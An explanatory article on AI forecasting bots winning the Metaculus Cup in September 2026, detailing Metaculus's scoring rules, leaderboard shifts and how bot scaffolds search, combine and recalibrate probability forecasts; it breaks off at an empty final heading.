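# AI forecasting bots' win in the Metaculus Cup of September 2026

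## The Metaculus Cup and the result of September 2026

The Metaculus Cup is a contest in which entrants estimate the probabilities of future events. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs it in spring, summer and fall seasons and lets AI systems compete against people. An AI system won the Cup for the first time in the Summer 2026 season, whose final standings came in September. AI systems also finished second and fifth, and humans finished third and fourth.

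The AI entrants are forecasting bots, which research each question and submit a probability without human help. Most run on a large language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, with added software that directs the model's research.

### Forecasts as probabilities

Most everyday predictions are too vague to check. Metaculus gives beginners the example of someone who warns of a big risk of recession "sometime soon". A forecaster would instead say there is a 60% chance of the US entering a recession in the next 12 months. That forecast has an event, a deadline and a probability, so a reader can compare it with what happened a year later.

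Even then, one outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good. If a forecaster gives a recession a 60% chance and none comes, the forecaster did allow a 40% chance of that. Probabilities can be tested over many forecasts, since about 60% of the events to which a person gives 60% should happen. Forecasters call this match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies calibration. Calibration is necessary but easy to achieve. In a city where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. That forecaster is only repeating the base rate, the frequency with which events of a given kind have happened in the past. A skilled forecaster moves away from the base rate in the right direction, and by the right amount, when the particular case calls for it.

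A simple percentage of correct answers does not measure skill. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that the percentage depends entirely on how hard the questions are, since anyone can correctly predict that the sun will rise tomorrow. He concludes that the only way to judge forecasters is to compare them on the same questions. The Cup does this by awarding points for how far an entrant's forecasts beat those of the other entrants.

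All of this requires questions with unambiguous answers. Alexander ran into this problem when he asked about the chance of halving the common cold, which could mean half as many colds or half as many people catching one. Metaculus therefore writes down in advance what will count as a yes, and later uses those criteria to decide the official answer, which forecasters call the resolution.

Metaculus questions can ask for a yes or no, one of several outcomes, or a quantity. In November 2026, the Metaculus front page showed a 10% chance that Vladimir Putin would visit the United States in December. For the number of US executions in 2026, it showed a probability for each outcome, including 41% for exactly 41 and about 25% each for 40 and for more than 41. For US online spending on Cyber Monday, it showed an estimate of $15.2 billion. These figures are Community Predictions, which combine forecasts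 from all Metaculus users and give more weight to recent ones.

Two groups serve as the human benchmark for forecasting bots. Superforecasters have a tested record of unusually accurate forecasts. The term comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found in his research tournaments that a small share of volunteers stayed well ahead of the rest. Pro forecasters are people Metaculus selects for their strong records and pays to forecast. Anyone can enter the Cup, whether or not they belong to either group.

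### What entrants do in a season

Metaculus releases new topical questions each week and offers $5,000 in prizes for the season. Alexander puts the total at about fifty questions. Most of them resolve within months, so forecasters can be scored soon, but their scores provide little evidence of how well they can forecast events as far off as 2040.

The questions cover a wide range of subjects. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes two recent ones in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), published in August near the end of the summer season. One was about the results of Ethiopia's election, for which Preseen's bot read PDFs in Amharic from the country's election board. The other was about the Pope's travels, for which the bot followed Vatican newsletters. Both answers depended on documents that were public but tedious to get at, and de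 Neufville thinks bots gain most on tedious work. He estimates that a language model does in half an hour the research that would take him a week.

Each season also has a guest forecaster, whom the Community Prediction tries to beat. The summer guest was the journalist Dylan Matthews, and Metaculus posted a question on whether the Community would beat him. One argument users posted under it was that guests seemed to win more often than people had supposed, since the guest had won in the spring. The guest for the fall season, which runs from August 28, 2026 to January 1, 2027, is Kiko Llaneras, and the prizes increase by $2,500 if the Community wins.

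The Cup is a fairly light-hearted event with a small prize pool. De Neufville compares the bots' recent tournament results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests. This affects how much readers can conclude from the final ranking.

### The final places

Mantic, a British start-up, ran one of the top two bots. Its *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026), published by Thinking Machines, reports that Mantic's system and one other AI system outperformed all of the more than 600 human forecasters in the Summer 2026 Cup, and that this had not happened before. Mantic did not name the other system or say which of the two placed higher.

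The standings late in the season looked different. De Neufville reproduced the leaderboard of August 20, when the top five were:

| Place on August 20 | Entrant | Type | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes | bot | 660.6 |
| 2 | benshindel | human | 620.6 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | human | 587.6 |
| 4 | cassi | bot | 556.7 |
| 5 | manticAI | bot | 533.0 |

Bots held five of the top ten places on that day. The leading bot is listed on the leaderboard only as laertes. Mantic entered manticAI. The bot cassi has the same name as the developer Cassi. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on questions drawn from prediction platforms.

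This table is a poor guide to the final order. After August 20, Mantic's bot passed benshindel, who was 87.5 points ahead, and Hippopotamus_bartholomeus, who was 54.6 ahead, to finish above every human. It also overtook at least one of the two bots above it to reach the top two. Late changes this large are possible because points depend on how questions resolve, and a few late resolutions can reorder entrants with similar scores.

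Earlier in the season, the rankings had also changed a lot. When Alexander checked them at the start of July, benshindel and MarcosO, two humans from the spring season's top ten, were in the top ten again, as were manticAI and laertes. Preseen's bot had dropped from third in the spring to 40th.

"More than 600 humans" is an accurate count of entrants but overstates the number of serious rivals, because most people who enter the Cup answer only some of the questions. In Summer 2025, 51 of 551 forecasters answered more than three-quarters of the questions. The figures were 42 of 539 in Fall 2025 and 54 of 1,130 in Spring 2026. If the summer of 2026 followed the same pattern, the winning bots beat about fifty committed human forecasters and several hundred who answered fewer questions. It was still a strong field, which included Benshindel, who placed in the spring top ten and was second in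 late August.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, cites the Cup as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. It is easier to defend the claim that they equal the best humans, because Metaculus ran a separate test over the same summer in which ten Pro forecasters finished ahead of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that the Pros' lead was too small to distinguish from zero.

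### From 25th place to first

Bots rose quickly in the rankings before the win. Early in the first quarter of 2025, two bots entered by Metaculus were ranked 277th and 299th in the Quarterly Cup, the Metaculus Cup's predecessor. In the cup reported in June 2025, the best bot came 25th. Mantic's bot then came eighth in Summer 2025 and fourth in Fall 2025, a season that ended in January 2026 according to the news article *A Watershed Moment for Machine Prescience* (2026). Mantic says 539 humans competed that fall, and at the time it called its fourth place the best AI result to date. In Spring 2026, the season before the win, Preseen's bot came third, behind two humans.

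Sources differ on how many entrants Preseen faced. South Park Commons, an investor in the company, writes that the bot came third out of 1,283, while Metaculus counted 1,130 humans that season. The larger figure may include bots, which would explain some or all of the difference. By either count, the spring field was about twice the size of those before and after it. The number of committed forecasters barely changed, however, so third place was not twice as hard to get in spring as in fall.

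These places are those of the best bot in each season, and the best of a growing group will tend to rise even if the typical bot does not improve. For comparison, Metaculus enters simple bots that combine a general-purpose model with a news search service and little else. The best-placed of these that Metaculus has reported came 37th in Summer 2025, 23rd in Fall 2025 and 33rd in Spring 2026. Among committed forecasters only, those places are at or below the middle each time. The comparison is rough, since the spring bot used a different company's model from the other two, but it suggests that bots reached the top of the table because of specialist builders such as Mantic and Preseen, and not because of language models alone.

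In the second quarter of 2026, Preseen's bot won Market Pulse, a Metaculus tournament limited to financial questions. South Park Commons describes this as the first time a bot beat a human field in any Metaculus tournament. The September win was the first across politics, diplomacy and the rest of the news, where entrants cannot rely on a long series of prices.

### The 15% forecast

Alexander reported at the start of July that Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup and a 95% chance of winning a Cup before 2030. A few top superforecasters told Alexander that they were no longer confident of beating the bots.

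An event with a 15% chance happens about one time in seven, so the win does not prove the forecast wrong. But it fits a pattern of forecasters underestimating bots. When Metaculus asked whether one of its own bots would reach the top 100 of the Quarterly Cup in early 2025, Pro forecasters gave it a 0.7% chance. The bots gave it 81%, and one of them did reach the top 100. Metaculus's explanation is that the Pros gave too much weight to the bots' poor early ranks. At the start of the Summer 2025 season, participants expected the top bot to score 40% of the average of the top humans, but Mantic's bot scored more than 80%.

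Three questions are a small sample, and the 0.7% case is probably an outlier, since Metaculus features it to illustrate how Pros and bots can disagree. Still, all three misses were in the same direction. People with good records at forecasting elections and wars were slow to see how fast the bots were improving, perhaps because base rates from past seasons are unreliable when performance changes from one season to the next.

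## How the Cup turns forecasts into a ranking

The Cup ranks entrants by their total points across all the season's questions. An entrant's points on each question measure how much more accurate they were than everyone else who answered it, averaged over the time the question was open. A high total requires good judgement, but also a forecast on every question and frequent updates, both of which are easier for a machine.

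### From opening to resolution

One question in the Summer 2025 season was whether Thailand would have a military coup before September. Like every Cup question, it had an opening date, a closing date after which nobody could change a forecast, and written criteria for deciding the answer. When Metaculus launched the Cup series, it planned to post about four questions each Friday and open them to forecasts the following Monday. The weekend gave entrants time to prepare and to point out unclear wording.

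Each forecast stands until the entrant changes or withdraws it. A change affects the score only from then on, so an entrant who gave a coup a 10% chance in June and lowered it to 2% in August would be scored on 10% until the change and on 2% after it.

Metaculus hides the Community Prediction when a question opens, usually for two to three days, so that the earliest forecasts do not sway later ones. In some tournaments, it has extended this period to weeks. In the Summer 2026 season, the question about whether the Community would beat Dylan Matthews already had 19 forecasters while their combined forecast was still listed as appearing "next week". Metaculus leaves bots out of the Community Prediction by default, so entrants normally see a forecast made by humans.

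Only Metaculus's administrators can resolve a question, and they go by the resolution criteria, not the accompanying background text. If reports from Bangkok had conflicted about whether the army had taken power, the administrators could have resolved the question as ambiguous. They can also annul a question when the facts are clear but the wording does not cover them. Ambiguous and annulled questions do not count towards the score.

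Metaculus's competition rules allow it to correct a mistaken resolution later, but its general policy is not to change places and prizes it has already announced (Metaculus, 2025). A correction after the results are announced would therefore be unlikely to change the ranking of the Summer 2026 Cup.

### The score at a single moment

All Metaculus scores are based on the logarithmic score, ln p, which is the natural logarithm of the probability p that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave the right answer 100% would score 0. Any lower probability gives a negative score, which falls without limit as p approaches zero. To prevent infinitely negative scores, Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.

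The score uses a logarithm because simpler rules can reward dishonesty. Suppose a forecaster's score were simply the probability they gave to the right answer, so that 80% earned 0.80. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* applies this rule to the chance of rolling a six. A forecaster who gave the true probability, about 17%, would average 0.72, but one who gave 5% would average 0.80. The logarithmic score is "proper", meaning that an honest forecast earns the best average score. In this example the honest forecast averages −0.45, compared with −0.54 for a forecast of 5% and −0.51 for one of 30%.

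Other proper rules include the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. Metaculus prefers the logarithmic score because it is more sensitive to forecasts of unlikely events. If one forecaster gives a coup 2%, another gives it 1%, and the coup happens, their Brier scores differ by only about 0.02. Their logarithmic scores differ by as much as if they had given it 80% and 40%, because in both cases one forecast is twice the other.

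The Cup uses a relative version, the peer score:

peer score = 100 × (ln p − the average of ln p over the other entrants)

Suppose three people forecast an event at 80%, 60% and 40%, and it happens. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.223, −0.511 and −0.916. The last two average −0.714, so the 80% forecaster gains 100 × (−0.223 + 0.714), or about 49 points. If the event does not happen, the probabilities given to the actual outcome are 20%, 40% and 60%, and the same forecaster loses about 90 points.

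| Forecast | Points if the event happens | Points if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +49.0 | −89.6 |
| 60% | +5.9 | +14.4 |
| 40% | −54.9 | +75.2 |

Each column adds up to zero because the points one forecaster gains are lost by others. The 80% forecaster could gain 49 points or lose 90, so the forecast gains points on average only if the event's true chance is above about 65%. Exaggerating can't improve a forecaster's expected score, because their own forecast doesn't affect their rivals' average. If everyone gives 98% to an event that then happens, everyone scores zero.

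### Averaging over time

The Cup averages the peer score over every moment between a question's opening and its scheduled close. In an example from Metaculus, three forecasters predict on a question that stays open for five days and resolves yes. Alex forecasts 80% throughout. Bailey forecasts 60% for three days and then withdraws. Cedar joins on the second day at 20% and stays to the end. Alex finishes with 96 points, Bailey with 10 and Cedar with −106.

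An entrant's coverage is the share of a question's life during which they have a forecast standing. Alex's coverage is 100%, Bailey's is 60% and Cedar's is 80%. Until March 2024, Metaculus used coverage as a separate multiplier in its tournament rankings. Now it matters because any time without a forecast counts as zero in the average. Bailey was earning about 8 points a day before withdrawing, and would have earned about 16 more by leaving the forecast in place.

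When a question resolves early, the remaining time counts as zero for everyone. If a coup had happened halfway through the Thai question's life, forecasters who had seen it coming would have received only half their average lead. Without this rule, entrants could game questions about whether something will happen by a deadline. Such questions can resolve yes at any time, but can resolve no only at the end. If only the time before resolution counted, a forecaster could start near 100%, since any early resolution would have to be a yes, and then move down as the deadline approached.

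A spot peer score uses the same formula but counts only the forecasts standing at one moment, usually when the Community Prediction becomes visible. For its bot tournaments, Metaculus uses the forecasts standing when the question closes. Updating a forecast matters a lot on Cup questions that stay open for weeks, but it hardly mattered in the bot tournament for the second quarter of 2025, where questions were open for only two hours.

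### Numbers and multiple options

When a question has several options, the score depends only on the probability given to the correct one. On the question about the number of US executions in 2026, a forecaster who gave the correct number 50% would gain about 69 points against a single rival who gave it 25%, however either of them divided the remaining probability among the wrong numbers.

For a quantity such as online spending, forecasters submit a curve showing how likely they think each value is. The score depends on the height of the curve at the value that occurred. A tall, narrow curve gains a lot of points if it covers that value and loses a lot if it doesn't. An estimate that narrowly misses can therefore score as badly as one that is far off. Many users found this counterintuitive when Metaculus surveyed them. Scoring the whole curve instead would have rewarded near misses, but opinion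 was fairly evenly split and Metaculus kept its existing method.

Metaculus adds a small constant to every curve and limits how sharp a peak can be, to avoid extreme results. Peer scores on numeric questions can range from −408 to +408, compared with −691 to +691 on yes-or-no questions. The curve's height can range from 0.01 to about 35, which alone would allow a difference of 816 points, so Metaculus evidently halves peer scores on numeric questions. Giving the right value twice as much weight as a rival does is therefore worth about 35 points on these questions instead of 69.

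### From scores to ranks

An entrant's rank depends on the sum of their peer scores, and each question they did not answer counts as zero. Metaculus can give less weight to questions whose answers are closely linked, but in 2025 it weighted all questions equally in the Cup's predecessor, the Quarterly Cup.

Ranking by average score would be fairer to people with little time, but it would give luck more influence. When Metaculus tried it for its site-wide rankings, the people at the top had answered fewer than five questions and had been extremely lucky. The choice of method can change the order considerably. In the bot tournament in the second quarter of 2025, two bots with averages good enough for the top five finished 22nd and 24th because they had answered too few questions.

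With hundreds of entrants, the gap between two people on a question they both answer is almost exactly 100 times the difference between their logarithmic scores, however the others forecast. The strength of the field matters when one of them skips the question. That person gets zero, while the other gets their full advantage over the field, which is larger when the field is weak. A good forecaster therefore loses more by skipping a question in a contest with many casual entrants.

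### Prize money and the rules on bots

A forecaster's share of the prize pool is proportional to the square of their total score. Metaculus introduced this rule in March 2024, and it was still in the FAQ in August 2026. Anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Since June 2025, Metaculus has not paid prizes below $50, and it divides that money among the higher scorers.

Results from a 2024 bot tournament on Metaculus show how squaring scores affects prizes. The winner scored 3,833 points and received $4,477, while the bot in tenth place scored 2,087 and received $1,326. The winner had 1.8 times as many points but received 3.4 times as much money. Squaring encourages strong forecasters to answer every question and start early, because each additional point is worth more to someone who already has many.

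Squaring the totals also creates a slight incentive to gamble. A guaranteed total of 400 points has a square of 160,000. An even chance of 300 or 500 has the same average total, but its average square is 170,000, so the expected prize money is about 6% higher. Metaculus describes the method as "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions. The Cup has only about fifty questions, so it may leave some room for such gambles.

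Bots can enter the Cup and appear in its rankings but cannot win its prizes, as Metaculus reminded developers in May 2026. Its general rule makes bots ineligible for prizes unless a contest specifically allows them. Bots can win money in Market Pulse, the financial tournament that Preseen's bot won, and in the $50,000 seasonal tournaments for bots only. Metaculus recommends the Cup to developers as a way to compare a bot with people. In the 2024 tournament, Metaculus divided the whole prize pool among the eligible entrants. If it did the same for the Summer 2026 Cup, the largest share went to the human in third place.

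The competition rules allow people to use AI tools as long as the forecasts they submit reflect their own decisions and understanding. Any of the humans near the top may have used a language model for research. The September result therefore compares bots working alone with people who were free to use AI, and does not show how well people forecast without it.

### What the scoring rewards

The simplest way to gain points is to answer every question. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 Metaculus analyses, reports that the developer of nostreambot, a leading open-source bot, found that the bot had lost about 150 points by missing ten questions. Only 128 points separated first place from fifth on the Cup leaderboard of August 20. People skip questions because they are busy or find a subject dull. Neither reason applies to bots, though they do miss questions when their software fails.

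Updating matters even when there is no news. Suppose a coup has a 10% chance of happening over a hundred days, and the risk is the same every day. If nothing has happened by day 90, the chance for the remaining ten days is only about 1%. If no coup happens at all, a forecaster who stays at 10% throughout scores about 5 points less than one who lowers the forecast daily. Many Cup questions have a deadline like this, and a person who failed to update twenty of them could lose about 100 points even if every initial forecast was sound.

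Delays lose an entrant more points when there is news. Suppose an announcement justifies moving a forecast from 50% to 95% on a question that stays open for thirty days. If the event later happens, an entrant who takes three days to react scores about 6 points less than one who reacts at once. A bot can check every open question several times a day, including overnight and at weekends. It can also forecast within minutes of a question's opening, while a person who first sees the question three days later scores zero for those days.

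Metaculus acknowledges this problem in a document explaining its scoring. It writes that forecasters may score poorly because they lacked time to update, not because of their judgement, which makes superior judgement harder to measure. It considered ranking people on their forecasts at the end of the hidden period, or a tenth of the way through a question's life, but chose time-averaged scores when it launched the Cup series. Its general reason for using them is that it wants to give readers forecasts that are accurate at any given time. A bot's constant attention is a strength for that purpose, but it distorts the results if the aim is to find out whether bots reason better than people.

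The need to avoid extreme errors favours bots less clearly. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one point if the forecaster is right and loses 230 if they are wrong, so it improves the expected score only if they are right more than about 99.6% of the time. Bots are prone to this kind of error. Some have mistaken an open question for one that had already resolved and submitted a near-certain forecast, and nostreambot lost 80 points on a single question because of a mix-up over units that a person would probably have noticed.

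Some developers protect their bots by capping forecasts. Capping a forecast at 97% instead of 99% lowers the score by 2 points if the bot is right and raises it by 110 if the bot is wrong. In Metaculus's survey of the Fall 2025 bot tournament, 47% of the top 15 prize-winners capped their forecasts, compared with 29% of the lower half of winners. Capping may not have caused the difference, since careful developers probably take other precautions too, but the arithmetic suggests that it helps.

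### Copying the Community Prediction

An entrant could try to do well without research by copying the Community Prediction. In the three-person example, the forecaster at 60% gained points whether or not the event happened. Under the logarithmic score, a bad miss loses many more points than a bold success gains, so a forecast in the middle tends to score higher than the average score of the forecasts around it. The Community Prediction is a median, so it has this advantage on question after question.

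Its record is very good. Metaculus reports that it averages 12.9 peer points per question and has ranked in the top ten on the site over every two-year period since 2016. In the Summer 2025 Cup it came third, while Mantic's bot came eighth. It would also have placed second among the bots in the tournament for the last quarter of 2024, according to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark*.

If the Community Prediction earned 12.9 points on each of fifty questions, it would collect about 645 points, enough for second place on the August 20 leaderboard. This estimate is rough because the average comes from the whole site and some Cup questions had yet to resolve. A forecaster who copied the Community Prediction would score lower, since there is nothing to copy while it is hidden. If it were hidden for three days of each thirty-day question, the copier's total would fall to about 580, still enough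 for fourth place that day. On a one-week question, the copier would lose three days out of seven.

Copying could therefore bring an entrant close to the top, but probably not to first place. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction at first partly to prevent copying, although its guide for Cup entrants recommends checking the crowd's forecast for insights. A bot could do better than copying by starting from the Community Prediction and updating as soon as news breaks, before enough people have updated to shift the median. It might then beat the crowd with little independent judgement about the original question. Spot peer scores from the end of the hidden period would show whether a bot had done this, because it would have had no crowd forecast to start from until then.

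## How a forecasting bot gets from a question to a probability

A bot that does not copy the crowd must build a forecast from the text of the question and whatever it can find online. Most work in roughly the same order. They read the resolution criteria, break the question into parts, search for evidence and look for a base rate. A language model then writes several separate forecasts, which the bot combines, corrects for known biases and submits. The bot may repeat the process as news comes in. Developers call the program that takes the language model through these steps a scaffold.

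### The template bot

Metaculus offers developers a template bot that skips several of these steps. It searches the news once, passes a summary to a language model with a prompt of about 30 lines, asks for five forecasts and submits a combination of them. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran 65 bots of this kind, most of which differed only in the language model they used.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reproduces the prompt for yes-or-no questions. The prompt casts the model as a professional forecaster at a job interview and supplies the question, its background, the resolution criteria with their fine print, the news summary and today's date. It also states that the criteria have not been met yet. Before answering, the model must write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one way the question could resolve no and one way it could resolve yes. The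 prompt adds that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. The answer ends with a probability between 0 and 100%.

These instructions guard against common mistakes. News reports focus on change, so a model that has just read a dozen of them may overestimate how likely change is. The reminder about the status quo counteracts this, and it suits Metaculus's questions, since 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring 2026 bot tournament resolved no. Describing both outcomes makes the model less likely to overlook one. But the prompt does not ask for a base rate, and the model cannot search again if the summary leaves out a crucial figure.

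The template costs about 11 cents a question to run, according to *Deploying a Forecasting Bot*, a developer's account of using it. It was also hard to beat for a long time. Versions of it came first in Metaculus's bot tournament in the first quarter of 2025 and second in the next. In spring 2026, the best version came 18th out of 173, and for the first time none of Metaculus's own bots reached the top ten. Metaculus takes this as a sign that developers have become much better at building scaffolds.

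### Reading and splitting the question

The bot first works out exactly what would count as a yes. It starts with the question's title, criteria and fine print, and should produce a literal statement of the conditions. Mistakes at this point are serious because every later step builds on them.

Metaculus' *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers* collects comments from 37 developers in the spring 2026 tournament, and several of their worst losses came from misread questions. One developer lost 90 peer points because the bot did not take into account that, by convention, the event in a Metaculus question has not happened yet. Another developer's worst miss, almost twice as bad as that developer's second worst, was on a question about something happening before a certain date. Only events after such a question opens count. If a question opens in June and asks whether a volcano will erupt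 before September, an eruption in May does not settle it. People learn these conventions by using the site, but a developer has to explain them to a bot.

Next, the bot can divide the question into smaller ones that are easier to research. One question in the spring tournament asked whether OpenAI would file a registration statement for a stock market listing before March 15, 2026. A bot might separately research whether the company had hired banks, how long other companies took to file after hiring banks, and whether a confidential draft would count.

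Splitting can go too far. *One Shot Is Not Enough* (Berman, 2026) describes building a bot for the same tournament. At one stage, Berman asked the model to list key drivers, background conditions, base rates and contrarian views all at once and then write a research plan. The more tasks the request contained, the worse the model did each of them. Berman reduced the step to listing the most important uncertainties and planning research on each.

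### Searching for evidence

The search step turns the plan into a summary of news and data. In the simplest version, the bot writes all its queries at the start, runs them together and passes on the results. In agentic search, the model reads the first results and bases its next queries on them.

Berman became convinced that a single round was not enough after the bot answered a question about whether the US Supreme Court would agree to hear at least ten new cases between February 24 and May 1, 2026. The court publishes its decisions in PDF files, one for each term. A careful forecaster would open several years of them, notice that the court takes few cases at that time of year, and give a probability of perhaps 10–15%. Berman's bot could not follow links or read PDFs. It found only the annual totals and gave 76.4%. With two weeks left, the court had taken three cases.

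Berman then built an agentic version, which searches, reads and searches again until it has addressed every uncertainty in the plan or run out of steps. Its notes can reach 25,000 words, so another model condenses them into a brief for the forecasting step. Berman's median peer score has since risen by more than 70%, though on different questions.

The AI laboratory of the hedge fund Bridgewater ran a better-controlled comparison with its system, the AIA Forecaster. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested two search services on 498 ForecastBench questions. The table shows the Brier scores. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% earns 0.25.

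| Type of search | First service | Second service |
|---|---|---|
| One round of three queries | 0.1174 | 0.1217 |
| Agentic search | 0.1140 | 0.1182 |

Without any search, the system scored 0.1230. Agentic search helped with both search services, but a single round with the first service did slightly better than agentic search with the second. The questions were all old, so some search results could have revealed the answer. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of results contained information from after the forecast date, and the score barely changed when they removed every suspicious result.

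The researchers also tested the system on open prediction markets, before the outcomes were known. On 64 markets that closed within about ten days, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, which is far worse than always answering 50%. Recent news matters most for questions that close this soon, so search would probably help less on longer-running ones.

The choice of search company seems to matter less than how the bot uses the service. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eleven bots with the same language model, DeepSeek-R1, but different search arrangements. Perplexity's service averaged 3.47 points per question and AskNews 3.23, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that the best-scoring service also changed from season to season.

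GreeneiBot2 won the spring 2026 bot tournament. According to its maker, it researches questions using AskNews, two Perplexity models and GPT-5 with web search, all at the same time. It also opens the links in the resolution criteria and takes screenshots for GPT-5 to read, or has a model operate a web browser. This could let it use pages that a text-only search cannot read. The bot then collects forecasts from several runs, combines them and checks that the result meets Metaculus's rules.

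Metaculus repeats this description but doesn't present it as the reason for the bot's success. One contest result also suggests caution about that explanation. In *Open Thread 419*, Alexander reports that GreeneiBot2 came ninth among 2,975 mostly human entrants in a forecasting contest run with Metaculus. A bot based on Metaculus's template came 11th.

### Finding a base rate

To calculate a base rate, the bot needs a set of similar past events and a count of how many turned out each way. One developer in Metaculus's survey built a library of such sets and showed the model the base rate before any news. The program also limited how far the model's forecast could differ from the base rate. The developer considered this the most useful part of the bot.

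The usual danger is applying a correct figure in the wrong way. Berman's bot started from the fact that the Supreme Court takes about 65–75 cases per term. It divided this by roughly 40 working weeks to get 1.6–1.9 cases a week, then multiplied by the nine and a half weeks the question covered to get 15–18 cases, well above ten. The arithmetic was correct, but the estimate relied on the wrong assumption that the court takes cases at a steady pace all year.

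If that assumption had been true and the cases had arrived independently, the chance of ten or more would have been above 90%. The bot's forecast of 76.4% was more cautious than its reasoning implied, and it would have been worse if the bot had simply used the calculated probability.

### Combining several forecasts

A language model can give quite different probabilities when it answers the same question twice. It may miss a key fact or use the wrong base rate in one run, and the wording of any answer is partly random. Most bots therefore generate several forecasts, each with its own reasoning, and combine them.

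Averaging forecasts from several runs helps because some of their errors cancel out. Suppose one run gives an event 40%, another gives it 80%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20. Their average forecast, 60%, scores 0.16, which is 0.04 better. The difference would be the same if the event did not happen. In Alur and colleagues' tests, a single run scored 0.1182 and the average forecast from ten runs scored 0.1140. Most of the improvement came from the first five runs.

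Combining a bot's forecasts does not cancel errors that every run shares. One developer found that a bot had made the same silly assumption about the resolution criteria in all its supposedly independent forecasts. Running models from different companies may reduce this risk. The open-source nostreambot includes xAI's model Grok because its forecasts tend to differ from those of the other models. Better research can increase the risk. After Berman's bot switched to agentic search, disagreement among its ten forecasts halved, and Berman began to worry that the shared brief was leading them all to the same conclusion.

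The median is a common way to combine forecasts because one extreme forecast hardly affects it. Alur and colleagues tried having another model read all the reasoning and decide, but this scored 0.1168, worse than a plain average. The model gave too much weight to outliers. When they made it pick the best of the ten forecasts, it scored 0.1191, about as badly as a single run.

The AIA Forecaster's final model, which Alur and colleagues call a supervisor, has a narrower job. It looks for points where the ten forecasts disagree and runs new searches to settle them, for example by checking a fact or looking up a base rate. It then proposes a new probability and rates its confidence in the change as high, medium or low. The system accepts the new probability only if confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the average. This version scored 0.1125, a small gain over plain averaging. The two weaker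 designs show that an extra model can easily make a forecast worse.

On numeric questions, a bot typically has the model estimate several percentiles, such as the value the answer has a 10% chance of falling below, and software draws the required curve through them. Some developers gained points without forecasting any better on questions whose answer had to be a whole number, such as a monthly count of aircraft deliveries. Their bots submitted curves with a narrow spike at each whole number and nothing in between, which people who have to draw the curve on the website can't easily do. Metaculus now converts such questions to a whole-number format when it notices the problem.

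### Moving a forecast away from 50%

Language models often hedge. Alur and colleagues found that a model may answer 60% when the evidence supports about 85%, or stop at 95% when the outcome is certain. They suspect the cause is training on human feedback. Changing the prompt did little to reduce the hedging, so they adjust the model's probability afterwards with a method called Platt scaling.

The method uses log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

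log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Log-odds are zero at 50%, so multiplying them by a number greater than one moves any other forecast further from 50%. The AIA Forecaster multiplies them by the square root of three, about 1.73. Alur and colleagues took this value from earlier theoretical work to avoid tuning the system to their test questions.

Suppose five runs give an event 55%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 90%. The median is 70%, so the odds are 0.70 / 0.30, or 2.33, and the log-odds are 0.847. Multiplied by 1.73, they become 1.468. To turn this back into a probability, the bot raises e to the power of 1.468, which gives odds of 4.34, and divides 4.34 by 5.34. The corrected forecast is 81%. The same correction has these effects on other forecasts:

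| Before | After |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 30% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 67% |
| 80% | 92% |
| 90% | 98% |
| 97% | 99.8% |

Under the Cup's logarithmic scoring, moving from 70% to 81% gains about 15 points if the event happens and loses about 47 if it does not. The change improves the expected score only if such events happen more than about 76% of the time. The same adjustment also worsens any forecast on the wrong side of 50%. On the Supreme Court question, it would have raised the forecast from 76% to 88% and lost about 71 more points if the answer was no.

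In Alur and colleagues' tests, the correction improved the score of the averaged forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than the supervisor's. The complete system also scored 0.1076, so it is unclear how much the supervisor adds once the forecasts are corrected.

Other evidence on the method conflicts. Metaculus recalibrated the bots' forecasts from two quarterly tournaments and improved their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. But in its spring 2026 survey, bots that pushed their forecasts towards the extremes tended to score lower, and several developers said they had tried this and stopped.

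This is probably because some models hedge and others do not. One developer blamed a poor season on a switch to Claude Opus 4.6, which turned out to be overconfident. A bot built on an overconfident model should multiply its log-odds by a number below one, which moves its forecasts towards 50%. Developers need a long record of resolved questions to find the right number, and changing the model can make that record useless.

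### Capping and updating

A bot that caps its forecasts should do so after any scaling. Otherwise, a forecast capped at 97% would go back up to 99.8%.

Bots mostly update a forecast by running the whole process again, though bots built only for the short questions in Metaculus's bot tournament may have no routine for updating. A rerun may change the forecast even when nothing has happened, because the model's answers vary from run to run. Combining more runs reduces this variation but costs more.

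The better prize-winning bots in fall 2025 spent about $1.40 per question. At that price, rerunning a bot daily on fifty questions that each stay open for thirty days would cost $2,100. Running the template bot on the same schedule would cost about $160.

One developer added an expensive model that used up the day's budget in about four questions, and the bot then submitted 50% for everything without warning. If the other entrants give an event a 5% chance and it does not happen, a bot that forecasts 50% loses about 64 points, when it would have lost none by submitting nothing.

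### Long pipelines and short ones

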